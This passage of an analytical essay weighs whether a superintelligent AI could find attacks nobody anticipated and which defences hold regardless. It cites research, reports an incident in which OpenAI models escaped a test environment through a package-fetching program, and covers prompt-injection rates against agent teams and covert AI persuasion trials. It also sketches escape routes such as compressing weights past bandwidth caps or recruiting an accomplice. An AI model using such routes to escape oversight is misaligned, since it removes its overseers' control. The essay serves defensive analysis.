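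The estimate depends on what counts as a new class. Linear cryptanalysis (1994), attacks that exploit a chip's calculation errors (1997) and RowPress could also count, and there may be others. Adding these three brings the average gap to less than four years. But someone could reasonably treat timing, power analysis, Spectre and Meltdown as one class and date code reuse from 1997. That leaves five classes, about eight years apart on average.

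These figures cover computing as a whole, and most new classes don't affect any particular system. To estimate the risk to one defence, we need a group of defences chosen before anyone knew which would fail. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) provides such a group, all 69 ciphers and signature schemes that NIST accepted into its quantum-resistant competition in 2017. By November 2023, researchers had broken 33 of them, 21 in the first round, which lasted a little over a year, and 12 of the remaining 48 over the next almost five years. The risk for a surviving design therefore fell from about 30% in the first year to about 6% a year.

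That 6% overstates how often a new class appears. Simple attacks broke some of these designs, and a single advance broke four of them. Bernstein also counts a design as broken if an attack is easier than searching for the key of a standard cipher, AES-128, even if no computer could come close to carrying out that attack. But he warns that designs nobody has broken may still be breakable.

Expert selection did not obviously help. NIST chose 28 designs for the second round, and researchers later broke 10 of them, compared with 2 of the 20 still unbroken designs it dropped. Bernstein, who had his own designs in the competition and has long criticised how NIST ran it, suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security. NIST's choices may also have attracted more attackers. Some of the breaks were connected, so the difference is weaker evidence against NIST's judgement than it would be if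 the breaks were independent.

### Why a list of surprises misleads

A list of famous failures leaves out every defence that held, which makes the past look more surprising than it was. More detail about the eight cases cannot correct this.

Secrecy makes the public record undercount attack classes. A count made from public sources in 1985 would have missed differential cryptanalysis, which IBM and the NSA had known about for over a decade. Other attack classes could be secret today. Most public discoveries come from researchers, who publish because it advances their careers. An intelligence agency has good reason to keep its discoveries secret, and a misaligned AI would too.

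The cases also look less surprising once their histories are known, because in all eight somebody already had part of the idea. Manufacturers knew about Rowhammer, aviation officials had considered suicide hijackings, and the US government had a secret programme to stop equipment from leaking information through radio waves. With SIKE, Sutherland says the extra information had always been a concern. Steven Galbraith, a mathematician quoted by StatNano (2022), said people had naturally worried about undiscovered attacks.

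This partly supports and partly weakens the premise that a superintelligence would find attack classes outside the set that people prepare for. Defenders could have listed more attack classes if they had taken faint warnings seriously. But it is only clear in hindsight which warnings would come true, and acting on every warning would have been prohibitively expensive. An attacker can be less selective. A superintelligence could go through decades of half-developed ideas and test each one against real systems, without needing any insight beyond human understanding.

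Kocher and colleagues offer a reason why so many ideas stay half-developed. The people who design ciphers, write software and build hardware often don't understand or check one another's work, so nobody sees how the parts interact. Rowhammer was a problem in electronics that became a problem in computer security, and the attack on SIKE needed geometry that few cryptographers knew. A single system with all of these skills would have fewer of these gaps in knowledge.

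People discovered every class in the table, while AI systems have only recently begun to find weaknesses in ciphers. The record therefore gives a minimum for what a smarter attacker could find, but it doesn't show how much more there is. Perhaps people have already found most of what exists, and even a superintelligence would soon run out of new classes. The SIKE attack makes that less plausible, at least for recent designs, since two people needed only a day or two to exploit a theorem that had been in print for 25 years.

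### How much damage the new classes did

Most real break-ins involve none of the attacks on this list. Attackers usually steal a password, trick an employee or exploit a flaw that the owner could have patched. This is a good reason to fix familiar weaknesses first, and a superintelligence would presumably use a stolen password too if it worked. But it is weaker evidence that novel attacks don't matter. Attackers have little reason to try novel attacks while easier methods work, and they might do so if those methods stopped working.

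Many of the new classes also gave attackers only part of what they needed. Power analysis typically requires access to the device. Return-oriented programming works only after the attacker has seized control of a program in some other way. Spectre and Meltdown let an attacker read data but not change it, and the attacker must first get some code running on the machine. Differential cryptanalysis did not make DES practical to break. People eventually abandoned DES because its key was too short to resist modern computers, a weakness that was apparent from the start.

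Defenders who dismiss a new class of attack because the first demonstration is weak may have little time before someone improves it. Rowhammer was at first a way to corrupt a few bits at random-looking places in memory. Within a few years, researchers had used it to take complete control of computers, steal confidential data and sabotage machine-learning systems.

### Whether surprises become rarer

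The gaps between the seven computing cases were about 6, 3, 8, 7, 4 and 4 years. They show no sign of getting longer, although seven cases are too few to establish a trend. New attack classes will probably keep appearing, partly because engineers keep building new things, which can have weaknesses that older ones lacked. Rowhammer, for example, did not affect old memory chips.

A design that stays the same has better prospects. In the competition data, its risk falls after the first year. Elliptic curves are an encouraging older example, and the common ciphers that use them rest on a different problem from SIKE's. Researchers broke one family of curves in the first decade, including an example in one of the original papers, but Costello wrote in 2021 that well-chosen curves had resisted ordinary computers for almost four decades. Cryptographers have known for most of that time that a large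 quantum computer would break them.

A long period without successful attacks can be misleading, though. Other public-key problems lost security gradually. McEliece's cipher, for example, appeared in 1978, and by 1988 researchers had made a typical version about 2,000 times easier to break, which users could offset by choosing larger keys. No attack weakened SIKE for a decade, and then one broke it completely. Small losses at least show that capable people are looking for attacks, whereas a lack of losses can also mean that hardly anyone has looked in the right place.

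A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of how likely a design is to keep lasting. If all we know is that it has lasted *n* years, the chance that it lasts another *m* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). In 2022, SIKE had lasted 11 years, so the rule gave it a 12/22 chance, or about 55%, of lasting ten more. Elliptic curves had lasted 36 years by 2021, so the rule gave them a 37/47 chance, or about 79%, of lasting another ten.

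Those odds assume that attackers keep searching at the same rate. If a superintelligence instead did the equivalent of a hundred years of human research on elliptic curves, the same rule would give the curves a 37/137 chance of surviving, or 27%. This is a crude way to represent greater intelligence, because a superintelligence might find attacks that no amount of ordinary research would.

The rule also assumes that every design breaks eventually, so it can't be evidence that no design is unbreakable. Bernstein makes a similar complaint about a published model in which every cipher falls after enough searching. Each broken cipher seems to confirm the model, while the survivors don't count against it because they may just need more searching.

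## Judging how far a smarter attacker can be predicted

The historical record gives only a minimum for what a smarter attacker could find. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to reason directly about how much further such an attacker's options might extend. His 2015 entry *Cognitive uncontainability*, in the online reference work Arbital, defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable if an observer can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind.

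### Predicting the moves and predicting the winner

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could have predicted each of its moves could have beaten Kasparov by playing them. None of Deep Blue's programmers played that well, so none of them could have predicted every move. The same reasoning applies to any agent that outperforms us. Another Arbital entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. An editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

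Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the argument to prediction "without machine aid". Deep Blue's programmers could have found its next move by running a second copy on the same position. A defender with a copy of a hostile AI could try this too, but the copy would need the same information as the original, which the defender is unlikely to have once the original has escaped. An AI can also be unpredictable without being smarter than us, for instance if it searches among options that people find hard to explore.

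We can easily predict that a stronger player will win, even though we can't predict their moves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point about the chess program Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book.

*Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference between unpredictable and random play with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities a human opponent would give Deep Blue's moves. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the human has no idea which it will choose, each gets a probability of 5%, so RandomBlue is equally likely to play any of them. The human gives the same probabilities to both programs' moves on every turn, but still expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that looks terrible is probably a blunder if RandomBlue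 makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the human has probably missed something.

Defenders gain little from predicting the outcome if it is their own defeat, but they can also predict some of what an attacker would need. An attacker with almost any goal would want computing power, so defenders can guard data centres without knowing what the attacker would do with them.

### Plans that nobody would recognise

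Strong cognitive uncontainability means that an agent's winning strategy depends on facts the observer doesn't know, so the observer wouldn't recognise it as winning even after seeing it. Yudkowsky's example is a person from the tenth century who wants to cool a house. That person might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but would never suggest an air conditioner, and wouldn't see that one would work even if shown a complete drawing. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, lets that heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it. Someone who doesn't know that pressure affects temperature has no reason to expect the device to produce cold air.

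Most historical surprises in computing were milder than this. A cryptographer who saw the attack on SIKE in 2021 could have checked it, since the theorem behind it was already in print. Rowhammer is a closer match. In 2005, a programmer who saw a program repeatedly read the same few memory locations would probably have thought it pointless, because the attack relies on electrical effects that programmers had no reason to know about. An engineer who designed memory chips might have seen the danger, though, so the plan wouldn't have baffled everyone.

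Strong uncontainability would undermine any defence that relies on people checking what an AI proposes. A careful reviewer can catch a harmful plan that nobody had thought of. But Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if a plan depends on facts people don't know, they can't tell from the plan whether its consequences will be good. Reviewers could reject everything they don't fully understand, but they would lose much of what makes the AI useful. They might also approve a dangerous plan because each step, such as reading memory, looks harmless.

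Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Arbital's arguments for and against expecting such plans to exist. One argument in favour is that people in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth but could not have anticipated twentieth-century technology, and we are unlikely to be the first generation to know all the true laws of nature. The other argument in favour is that we understand some domains poorly, especially human psychology, and past discoveries of how to exploit them were often surprising.

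But we understand some domains very well. Nobody, however smart, can beat correct play at noughts and crosses. Nor can anyone turn lead into gold with chemicals, because chemical reactions don't change one element into another. The lack of any sign of aliens is also slight evidence that even the most advanced agents face limits, because it would be harder to explain if some undiscovered physics allowed travel faster than light.

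The historical argument makes it likely that important unknown facts exist, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly a superintelligence would find them. What we have learned since the tenth century took many experiments as well as a lot of thought. A superintelligence might need experiments too, which would take time and require equipment that defenders could notice.

The chemistry argument is sound, but it rules out only chemical ways of turning lead into gold. Physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from lead in a particle accelerator, through nuclear rather than chemical reactions, and an attacker who wanted gold could also steal it. The rules of a well-understood domain limit what an attacker can do within it, but the attacker may be able to reach the same goal by other means.

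### How well anyone understands persuasion

Persuasion is one of Buterin's three routes to an AI takeover, and researchers still struggle to predict what makes it work. One influential theory is that a message persuades better if the sender tailors it to the recipient. Another is that people change their minds for longer if they have to think hard, for example in a debate. Lisa Argyle and colleagues tested both ideas by having an AI argue with nearly 3,700 Americans, as Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. Views shifted by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation worked better than a single generic paragraph.

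A newer rule, that AI systems persuade people mainly by supplying a lot of information, also proved unreliable. It came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive made them less accurate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused that study's most effective instruction, which told the AI to rely on information. The instruction made some models slightly more persuasive, but it reduced the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from about 17 percentage points to 13.

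Poor understanding leaves room for powerful unknown techniques, but it doesn't prove that any exist. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds, and were more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for charity. This advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster rather than from an unknown technique. Coached experts could match the AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages.

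Persuasion also seems much harder outside a formal experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a trial with 3,160 people in which a chatbot argued against some users' opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this changed opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation, which ordinary users can avoid. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise found no evidence that the persuasive abilities AI systems show in studies have carried over to the real world.

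These results are reassuring about today's systems and mass opinion, but an attacker who wants a password may need to influence only one employee, and could pick the most susceptible one and try deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes such manipulation from persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. *AGI Ruin* cites optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs that human brains can respond in strange ways. That is some evidence of undiscovered weaknesses, but optical illusions don't show that someone can be made to hand over a password. No experiment so far sets an upper limit on what a superintelligence could talk someone into.

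### What the impossibility proof covers

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turned the chess argument into a proof by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is weaker than it sounds. He accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and the full title of the published version of *Unpredictability of AI* limits the claim to predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Someone who can't predict all of an agent's actions may still be able to predict most of them, or know for certain what the agent can't achieve. For example, if Stockfish starts a chess game with only its king, its opponent can't predict where the king will go but knows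 that Stockfish will never deliver checkmate, because a lone king can't.

Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The proof doesn't establish this, because defenders don't need to predict every action if something rules out the harmful effects, as mathematical proofs and physical limits sometimes do.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by three Google DeepMind researchers (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), gives a more precise result. They consider an observer who has watched an AI in one environment and wants to predict what it will do in another. They call the AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision. To make prediction easier, they assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise and that the AI fully understands the effects of its decisions in the first environment.

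Even so, the observer may learn very little. In one example, an AI has learned how two treatments affect a disease, and doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two beliefs about the disease would each explain everything the AI has done so far but lead it to prefer opposite treatments for the new patients. In other cases, an observer who knows exactly how the environment has changed can rule out some decisions. But if the observer knows only which part has changed, and not how, past behaviour never rules out any decision.

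This result holds even if the AI is no smarter than the observer. It undermines attempts to infer from an AI's good behaviour in tests that it will behave well in a very different situation. However, the result concerns what the AI would choose, and some defences work whatever the attacker chooses. A bank that keeps only $10,000 in a branch can't lose more than that in a robbery there, even if it has no idea how the robbers will get in.

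### Attacks that nobody has named

In reply to the AI 2027 scenario, Buterin argued that biological weapons, hacking and persuasion could each fail to give an AI control of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, opened a discussion of that reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), where the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that a superintelligence's chosen method would be "probably better than any specific plan we can come up with". On this view, refuting the plans in AI 2027 does not show that a superintelligence would fail, just as refuting a beginner's suggested moves would not show that Deep Blue would lose.

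Unnamed plans matter even if each is unlikely to work. Suppose an attacker has 300 such plans, each with a 1% chance of being workable. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one plan is workable is about 95%. That figure depends heavily on independence, though. If all 300 plans need a germ to get through the same air filter, a single fact about the filter might defeat every one of them.

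Demski's argument also doesn't show whether the attacker's best available plan would succeed, since even the best move in a hopeless chess position loses. But it does show that defenders can't become confident by refuting plans one at a time. They need a reason to expect the attacker to fail that also applies to plans nobody has thought of.

Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that careful preparation could defeat any particular strategy, including bioweapons, if a rival company had a friendly superintelligence to help. But he feared that a more advanced hostile AI would find a strategy the defenders had missed, or would sabotage their preparations. He challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario in which the defences work, and predicted that the attempt would expose problems, such as who could build the defences in time. Writing such a scenario is a good way to find gaps in a plan for defence,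 but even a convincing one would describe only one possible course of events. The same is true of a scenario in which the defenders lose. Another commenter, Gavin Runeblade, suspected that arguments about methods of attack are often really arguments about how much smarter than humans a superintelligence would be.

### Whether the claim is testable

The objection may seem unfalsifiable, because it would survive even if every named plan were refuted. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They mainly criticise the book's theory of what AI systems want. They ask that a theory about superintelligence make falsifiable predictions about earlier systems, rather than demanding evidence from a superintelligence,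 which would be unreasonable. That standard is fair here too.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of unpredictability by saying that they predict outcomes, which chess players can check by playing Stockfish. But success at chess doesn't establish that greater intelligence wins in the wider world, where an agent may lack information, time or equipment. Yudkowsky also argues in *AGI Ruin* that many problems with superintelligence won't appear in weaker systems. He may be right, but the more problems this is true of, the less anyone can learn about superintelligence by testing existing systems.

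In a better test, security experts would list every type of attack they think might succeed against a defence before a strong AI system attacks it. If nearly all the successful attacks were on the list, and this stayed true as AI systems improved, uncontainability would look less likely in that domain. To test the strong form, experts could read each of the AI's plans in advance and guess whether it would work. If their guesses got worse as AI systems improved, that would support Yudkowsky's view. Neither test could establish what a superintelligence would do, but defenders who say their system would stop one have the same problem.

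### Rating a domain

Uncontainability depends on the domain as well as the agent. Arbital's *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if it has too many possible strategies for people to search and its known rules don't let them easily rule events out. Defenders can turn this into a rough test by asking how complete the known rules are, how many channels connect the domain to the rest of the world, and whether it includes people.

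| Domain | Known rules | Channels out | People involved | What defenders can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game on paper | Complete | None | None | Anything the rules forbid |
| Board game in a real room | Complete for the pieces only | Several | Opponent and referee | Little beyond the board |
| Cipher as mathematics | Complete, with unknown consequences | None | None | Only what someone has proved |
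| Cipher in use | Incomplete | Several | Everyone with access to a key | Less than for the mathematics |
| Office network | Very incomplete | Many | All staff and suppliers | A few effects, if the design is simple enough |
| Election campaign | Mostly unknown | Too many to list | Everyone | Almost nothing about persuasion |

The board game has two rows because, as Arbital's *Logical game* explains, chess as pure logic is a different domain from chess in a room. In a room, a player can bribe the opponent or move the pieces while nobody is looking. Stockfish with its lone king could still win by talking its opponent into resigning. Some ways of influencing an outcome are hard to notice. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and error, that was meant to produce a clock circuit but arranged the transistors into a radio.

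A cipher's rules are complete in that anyone can look up every step. SIKE's rules were too, yet two mathematicians found a consequence that everyone else had missed. Complete rules therefore protect a defender only to the extent that someone has worked out their consequences. Once the cipher runs on a real device, an attacker can also measure the device's running time and power use, or approach the people who hold the keys.

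Nobody knows all the rules of an office network. It runs millions of lines of code from dozens of suppliers, on hardware that may have flaws like Rowhammer. Email, visitors and software updates connect it to the outside, and any employee might give away a password. Defenders can make attacks easier to predict by removing software and connections. For example, a machine that runs one short program and accepts only a number from 1 to 10 is much easier to reason about than a laptop.

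An election campaign does badly on all three measures. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns are already using AI to text voters before the 2026 midterms. The small effect in Kalla's trial is the best reason for calm, but no theory of persuasion is good enough to show that future systems will be similarly limited. The vote count is a separate domain and rates better, because its rules are short and officials can count paper ballots by hand, without computers, in front of observers from rival parties. A superintelligence that wanted to decide an election would probably find it easier to influence voters than to falsify such a count.

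## Finding defences that do not depend on predicting the attacker

Some defences work even against plans that nobody has thought of, because they rely on limits set by mathematics or physics. One useful way to compare them is to ask which assumptions would have to be false for each one to fail.

### A cipher that more thinking can't break

The one-time pad is a cipher that adds a random key to a message, letter by letter. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that someone who intercepts the encrypted message learns nothing about its contents, even with unlimited time and computing power. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security.

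In *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, Reyzin imagines that Alice gives Bob secret instructions before he leaves on a mission. Suppose they agreed on the random key KXQD, and Alice now wants to tell Bob to STAY. She numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 from any total above 25.

| | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 |
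|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | S (18) | T (19) | A (0) | Y (24) |
| Key | K (10) | X (23) | Q (16) | D (3) |
| What Alice sends | C (2) | Q (16) | Q (16) | B (1) |

Bob subtracts the key from CQQB and gets STAY. An eavesdropper can try all 456,976 four-letter keys, and one of them will give STAY. But the key XFMX gives FLEE, and other keys give HELP, WAIT and every other combination of four letters. Alice was equally likely to pick any of these keys, so CQQB is no better evidence for STAY than for FLEE. An eavesdropper who was 70% sure of STAY before intercepting the message should still be 70% sure afterwards. A superintelligence might start with a better guess because it knows more about Alice, but it can't learn anything from CQQB except the message's length.

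The proof requires a key that is random, at least as long as the message, known only to Alice and Bob, and never used again. Soviet intelligence agencies used one-time pads in the 1940s, but the people who made the pads duplicated some pages. When two encrypted messages share a key, subtracting one from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between two pieces of ordinary language, from which a patient analyst can often recover both. The US Army's Venona project eventually decrypted about 3,000 Soviet messages.

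An attacker could also photograph the key, bribe the courier who delivers it or exploit a random-number generator whose output isn't quite random. Besides, the proof covers only secrecy. Someone who correctly guesses that CQQB means STAY can replace it with letters that Bob will decode as FLEE.

Most ciphers avoid the problem of delivering huge keys by using short ones. A 256-bit key can protect a whole hard disk. But nearly every wrong key turns the disk's contents into gibberish, so an attacker who could try every key would recognise the right one. Users therefore rely on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a mathematical problem (here, finding the key) takes too long to solve. A smarter attacker can't make Shannon's theorem false, but it might discover that a hardness assumption was false, as happened with SIKE.

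### The four parts of a proof about software

Formal verification is a computer-checked proof that a model of a system has a stated property. Take a program that returns the larger of two numbers. There are about 18 billion billion pairs of 32-bit numbers, so a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to get through them. A proof covers every pair at once, in four steps:

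1. Write a specification of what the program must do. Here, the result must be one of the two numbers and must be at least as large as the other.
2. Build a model, which is a mathematical description of the program and the machine that runs it.
3. Prove that the model meets the specification. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first, and otherwise it returns the second. The result is right in both cases.
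4. Run a checker, a small program that confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

A bad specification can pass all four steps. If it required only that the result be at least as large as both inputs, a program that always returned the largest number the computer can store would have a valid proof, even though it would be useless.

### What the proofs about seL4 cover

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that decides which other programs may use which parts of a computer's memory and processor. An attacker who controls the kernel controls everything that runs on top of it. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of verified code, whereas the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009, and the verification took 22 person-years, according to Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*.

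The developers proved that the kernel's specification prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission, and that the kernel's code, written in C, does exactly what the specification describes. For some processors, automatic tools also check the machine code against the C code, so users of those versions don't have to trust the compiler, which translates C into machine code.

Proving that code matches its specification rules out whole classes of attack without anyone having to imagine them. For example, a buffer overflow makes a program do something outside its specification, so code with such a proof can't have one. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes the kernel as "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)".

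seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out those assumptions. On ARM processors, about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code must be right, as must about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must not overwrite the kernel. The hardware must also behave as the model predicts, and Rowhammer shows how that can go wrong. Researchers published it five years after the main proof. The proof remained valid, but it doesn't describe a computer in which reading one row of memory can change the next.

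The proof that programs can't read one another's secrets leaves out timing, the source of leaks like Spectre. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains how to include it. The kernel would have to divide every cache between programs or wipe it when switching from one program to another, and then wait a fixed time so that the wiping reveals nothing. But the common processors that researchers examined had no instruction for wiping many of these caches. An experimental processor now has the missing instructions, and Sison's group is working on proofs that use them. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* also lists a proof for computers with several processor cores as work in progress.

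Sison describes another gap, between the specification and the manual. Programmers rely on the manual's plain-English account of what each request to the kernel does, but nobody had proved that the specification matches it. Proofs for a few of these requests are almost complete.

The developers of seL4 report that nobody has found a functional defect in its verified code in more than 15 years. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of code and assumption that the proofs do not cover, including assumptions about hardware and compilers. The clean record alone is weak evidence, because attackers have probably tried less hard to break seL4 than to break Windows. The contrast between the verified and unverified parts of seL4 is more convincing, because the same people used and tested both.

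### Keeping the trusted part small

Nobody has verified anything as large as Windows, but designers can trust a small component and arrange the system so that the rest can misbehave without doing much harm. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applies this approach to a team of AI agents that pays a company's bills. Each agent runs in its own compartment and can contact another compartment only if it holds a capability, a permission that no program can forge. The agent that reads email has no capability for the bank, so it can't pay anyone, even if a malicious email instructs it to. One agent has to approve each payment and a different one has to make it.

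In a standard test where attackers hide instructions in text that agents read, limiting the agents' capabilities cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. Even when the attacker controlled an agent's code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks. But the kernel can't distinguish harmful permitted actions from harmless ones. The approval agent can approve a false invoice, and hidden instructions can pass from agent to agent in permitted messages. A superintelligence inside such a system would look for harmful combinations of permitted actions. Alhindi's design at least lets people search for these combinations first, because all the permissions are in one place and can't change once the system starts.

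Isolation also depends on whatever connects the isolated system to the outside. Alhindi recalls that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in its only exit, a program that fetched software packages for them. Simple hardware can reduce the risk of such flaws. A data diode, for example, is a link with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so data can travel in only one direction and software can't reverse the flow.

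A cap on how much data can leave works in a similar way. If the only cable out of a data centre can carry 1 gigabyte a day, an AI whose weights take up 1,000 gigabytes would need nearly three years to copy them out. The AI might not need to send that much data if it could compress the weights or send a smaller program that served the same purpose. The cap also wouldn't stop short messages, and a single sentence could be enough to recruit an accomplice.

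### Limits that come from physics

At room temperature, an ordinary computer must use at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information. Trying every 256-bit key would therefore take more than 10⁵⁶ joules, over a trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. No attacker can do that, but the limit applies only to trying every key on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could in principle find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, and energy alone doesn't rule that out. A mathematical shortcut might need hardly any energy.

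Some thieves steal cars by relaying radio signals between a parked car and the key inside its owner's house. The car could defeat them by checking that the key is nearby. It would send the key a random question and unlock only if the reply arrived within 20 nanoseconds, not counting the time the key needs to calculate it. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the key must be within 3 metres for the signal to get there and back in time. If the key were 100 metres away, the round trip would take more than 600 nanoseconds, and no relay can shorten that. The thief would have to predict the question, copy the secret inside the key or steal the key itself.

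Some weapons need scarce materials. A nuclear bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and even a perfect design is harmless without them. Guarding and counting these materials therefore restricts attackers whose plans nobody can predict. But this limit is less firm than the speed of light, because a superintelligence might invent a cheaper way to enrich uranium or persuade a government to hand some over. Guarding materials also helps little against germs, since a tiny sample can multiply.

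The table ranks these defences from least to most dependent on what the attacker knows. It includes a list of known scam websites for comparison.

| Defence | What it rests on | How an attacker could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | A theorem | Get the key, or exploit one that is reused or predictable |
| Deadline for a radio reply | The speed of light | Predict the question, or get the key or its secret |
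| Data diode | Hardware simple enough to inspect | Find another connection, or get a person to carry data |
| Verified kernel | A theorem about a model of the computer | Exploit a difference between the model and the computer, or misuse permitted actions |
| Control of bomb materials | Present methods of production, and honest inspectors | Find a new method, or steal the materials |
| Ordinary cipher | An unproved belief about mathematics | Find a shortcut |
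| List of scam websites | Knowledge of past attacks | Set up a new website |

The order near the bottom is debatable. Many people would trust a well-studied cipher more than a government's inventory of plutonium, and they might be right. A high rank also doesn't mean that a defence rarely fails in practice, as the Soviet pads show.

### Extending proofs beyond the computer

Some researchers want guarantees like seL4's for AI itself. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building advanced AI so that it provably meets human requirements, and they expected AI to make such proofs practical soon. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, described the parts such a guarantee would need. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines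 which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

Critics object that a proof about a model doesn't cover the physical world. seL4's developers accept this, writing that there will always be "some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world" that people have to check in other ways. This is manageable for a processor, because engineers design it to follow a written description, but nobody has a comparable description of the human body or of public opinion. To prove that a chemical factory can't make anything harmful, one would have to know which substances harm people, including those nobody has ever made.

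A more cautious model can remove some of the need for prediction. Instead of predicting the effects of every possible substance, a factory's designers could prove that its machinery can make only five products, all of which people have used safely for decades. They would still have to check that the real machinery matches the model, but that involves studying valves and pumps rather than the effects of unknown substances. The factory couldn't make a new medicine, however, and an AI restricted in the same way would lose much of its value. The approach also offers little protection against persuasion, because nobody can say in advance which sentences are safe.

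### What AI has verified so far

Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation about cheaper proofs is coming true for software. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, an operating-system kernel used for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, not counting rented computers. The proof covers the machine code itself and holds even if the power fails at any moment. The verification also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard description of the processor.

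Those costs leave out the time of two experts, who typed more than 6,000 instructions to the agents. The price of a flat-rate subscription also may not reflect how much computing the agents used. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that having AI prove the 70,000 to 140,000 statements in seL4's verification would cost $0.9–1.8 million at pay-as-you-go prices. Even that is probably less than the salaries for 22 person-years of expert work.

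Maintaining the proof also takes less work. Any change to xv6's code alters the machine code and breaks parts of the proof, but the agents typically needed only 35 minutes to repair it. This matters because a proof about last year's version doesn't protect people who have since installed an update.

The xv6 proof doesn't show that programs can't learn one another's data, or that the system will keep responding. The proof's model also needed correcting. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing it with a circuit board, an emulator and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. At one stage, they had a theorem that files would survive a crash, but it assumed that the computer started each time with a brand-new disk. The theorem was true under that assumption, so the checker accepted it. They discovered the problem when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished.

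An attack on another AI-verified program suggests that the remaining flaws tend to be outside the verified code. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression program, in the proof language Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had an AI agent attack the program with 105 million test runs, without telling it that the code was verified. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte file could crash the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified, and the underlying code that Lean programs run on had a buffer overflow.

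The theorem about zlib would not have prevented the crash even if it had covered that part, because it applies only to files that the program compressed itself, and an attacker can send a file that no compression program produced.

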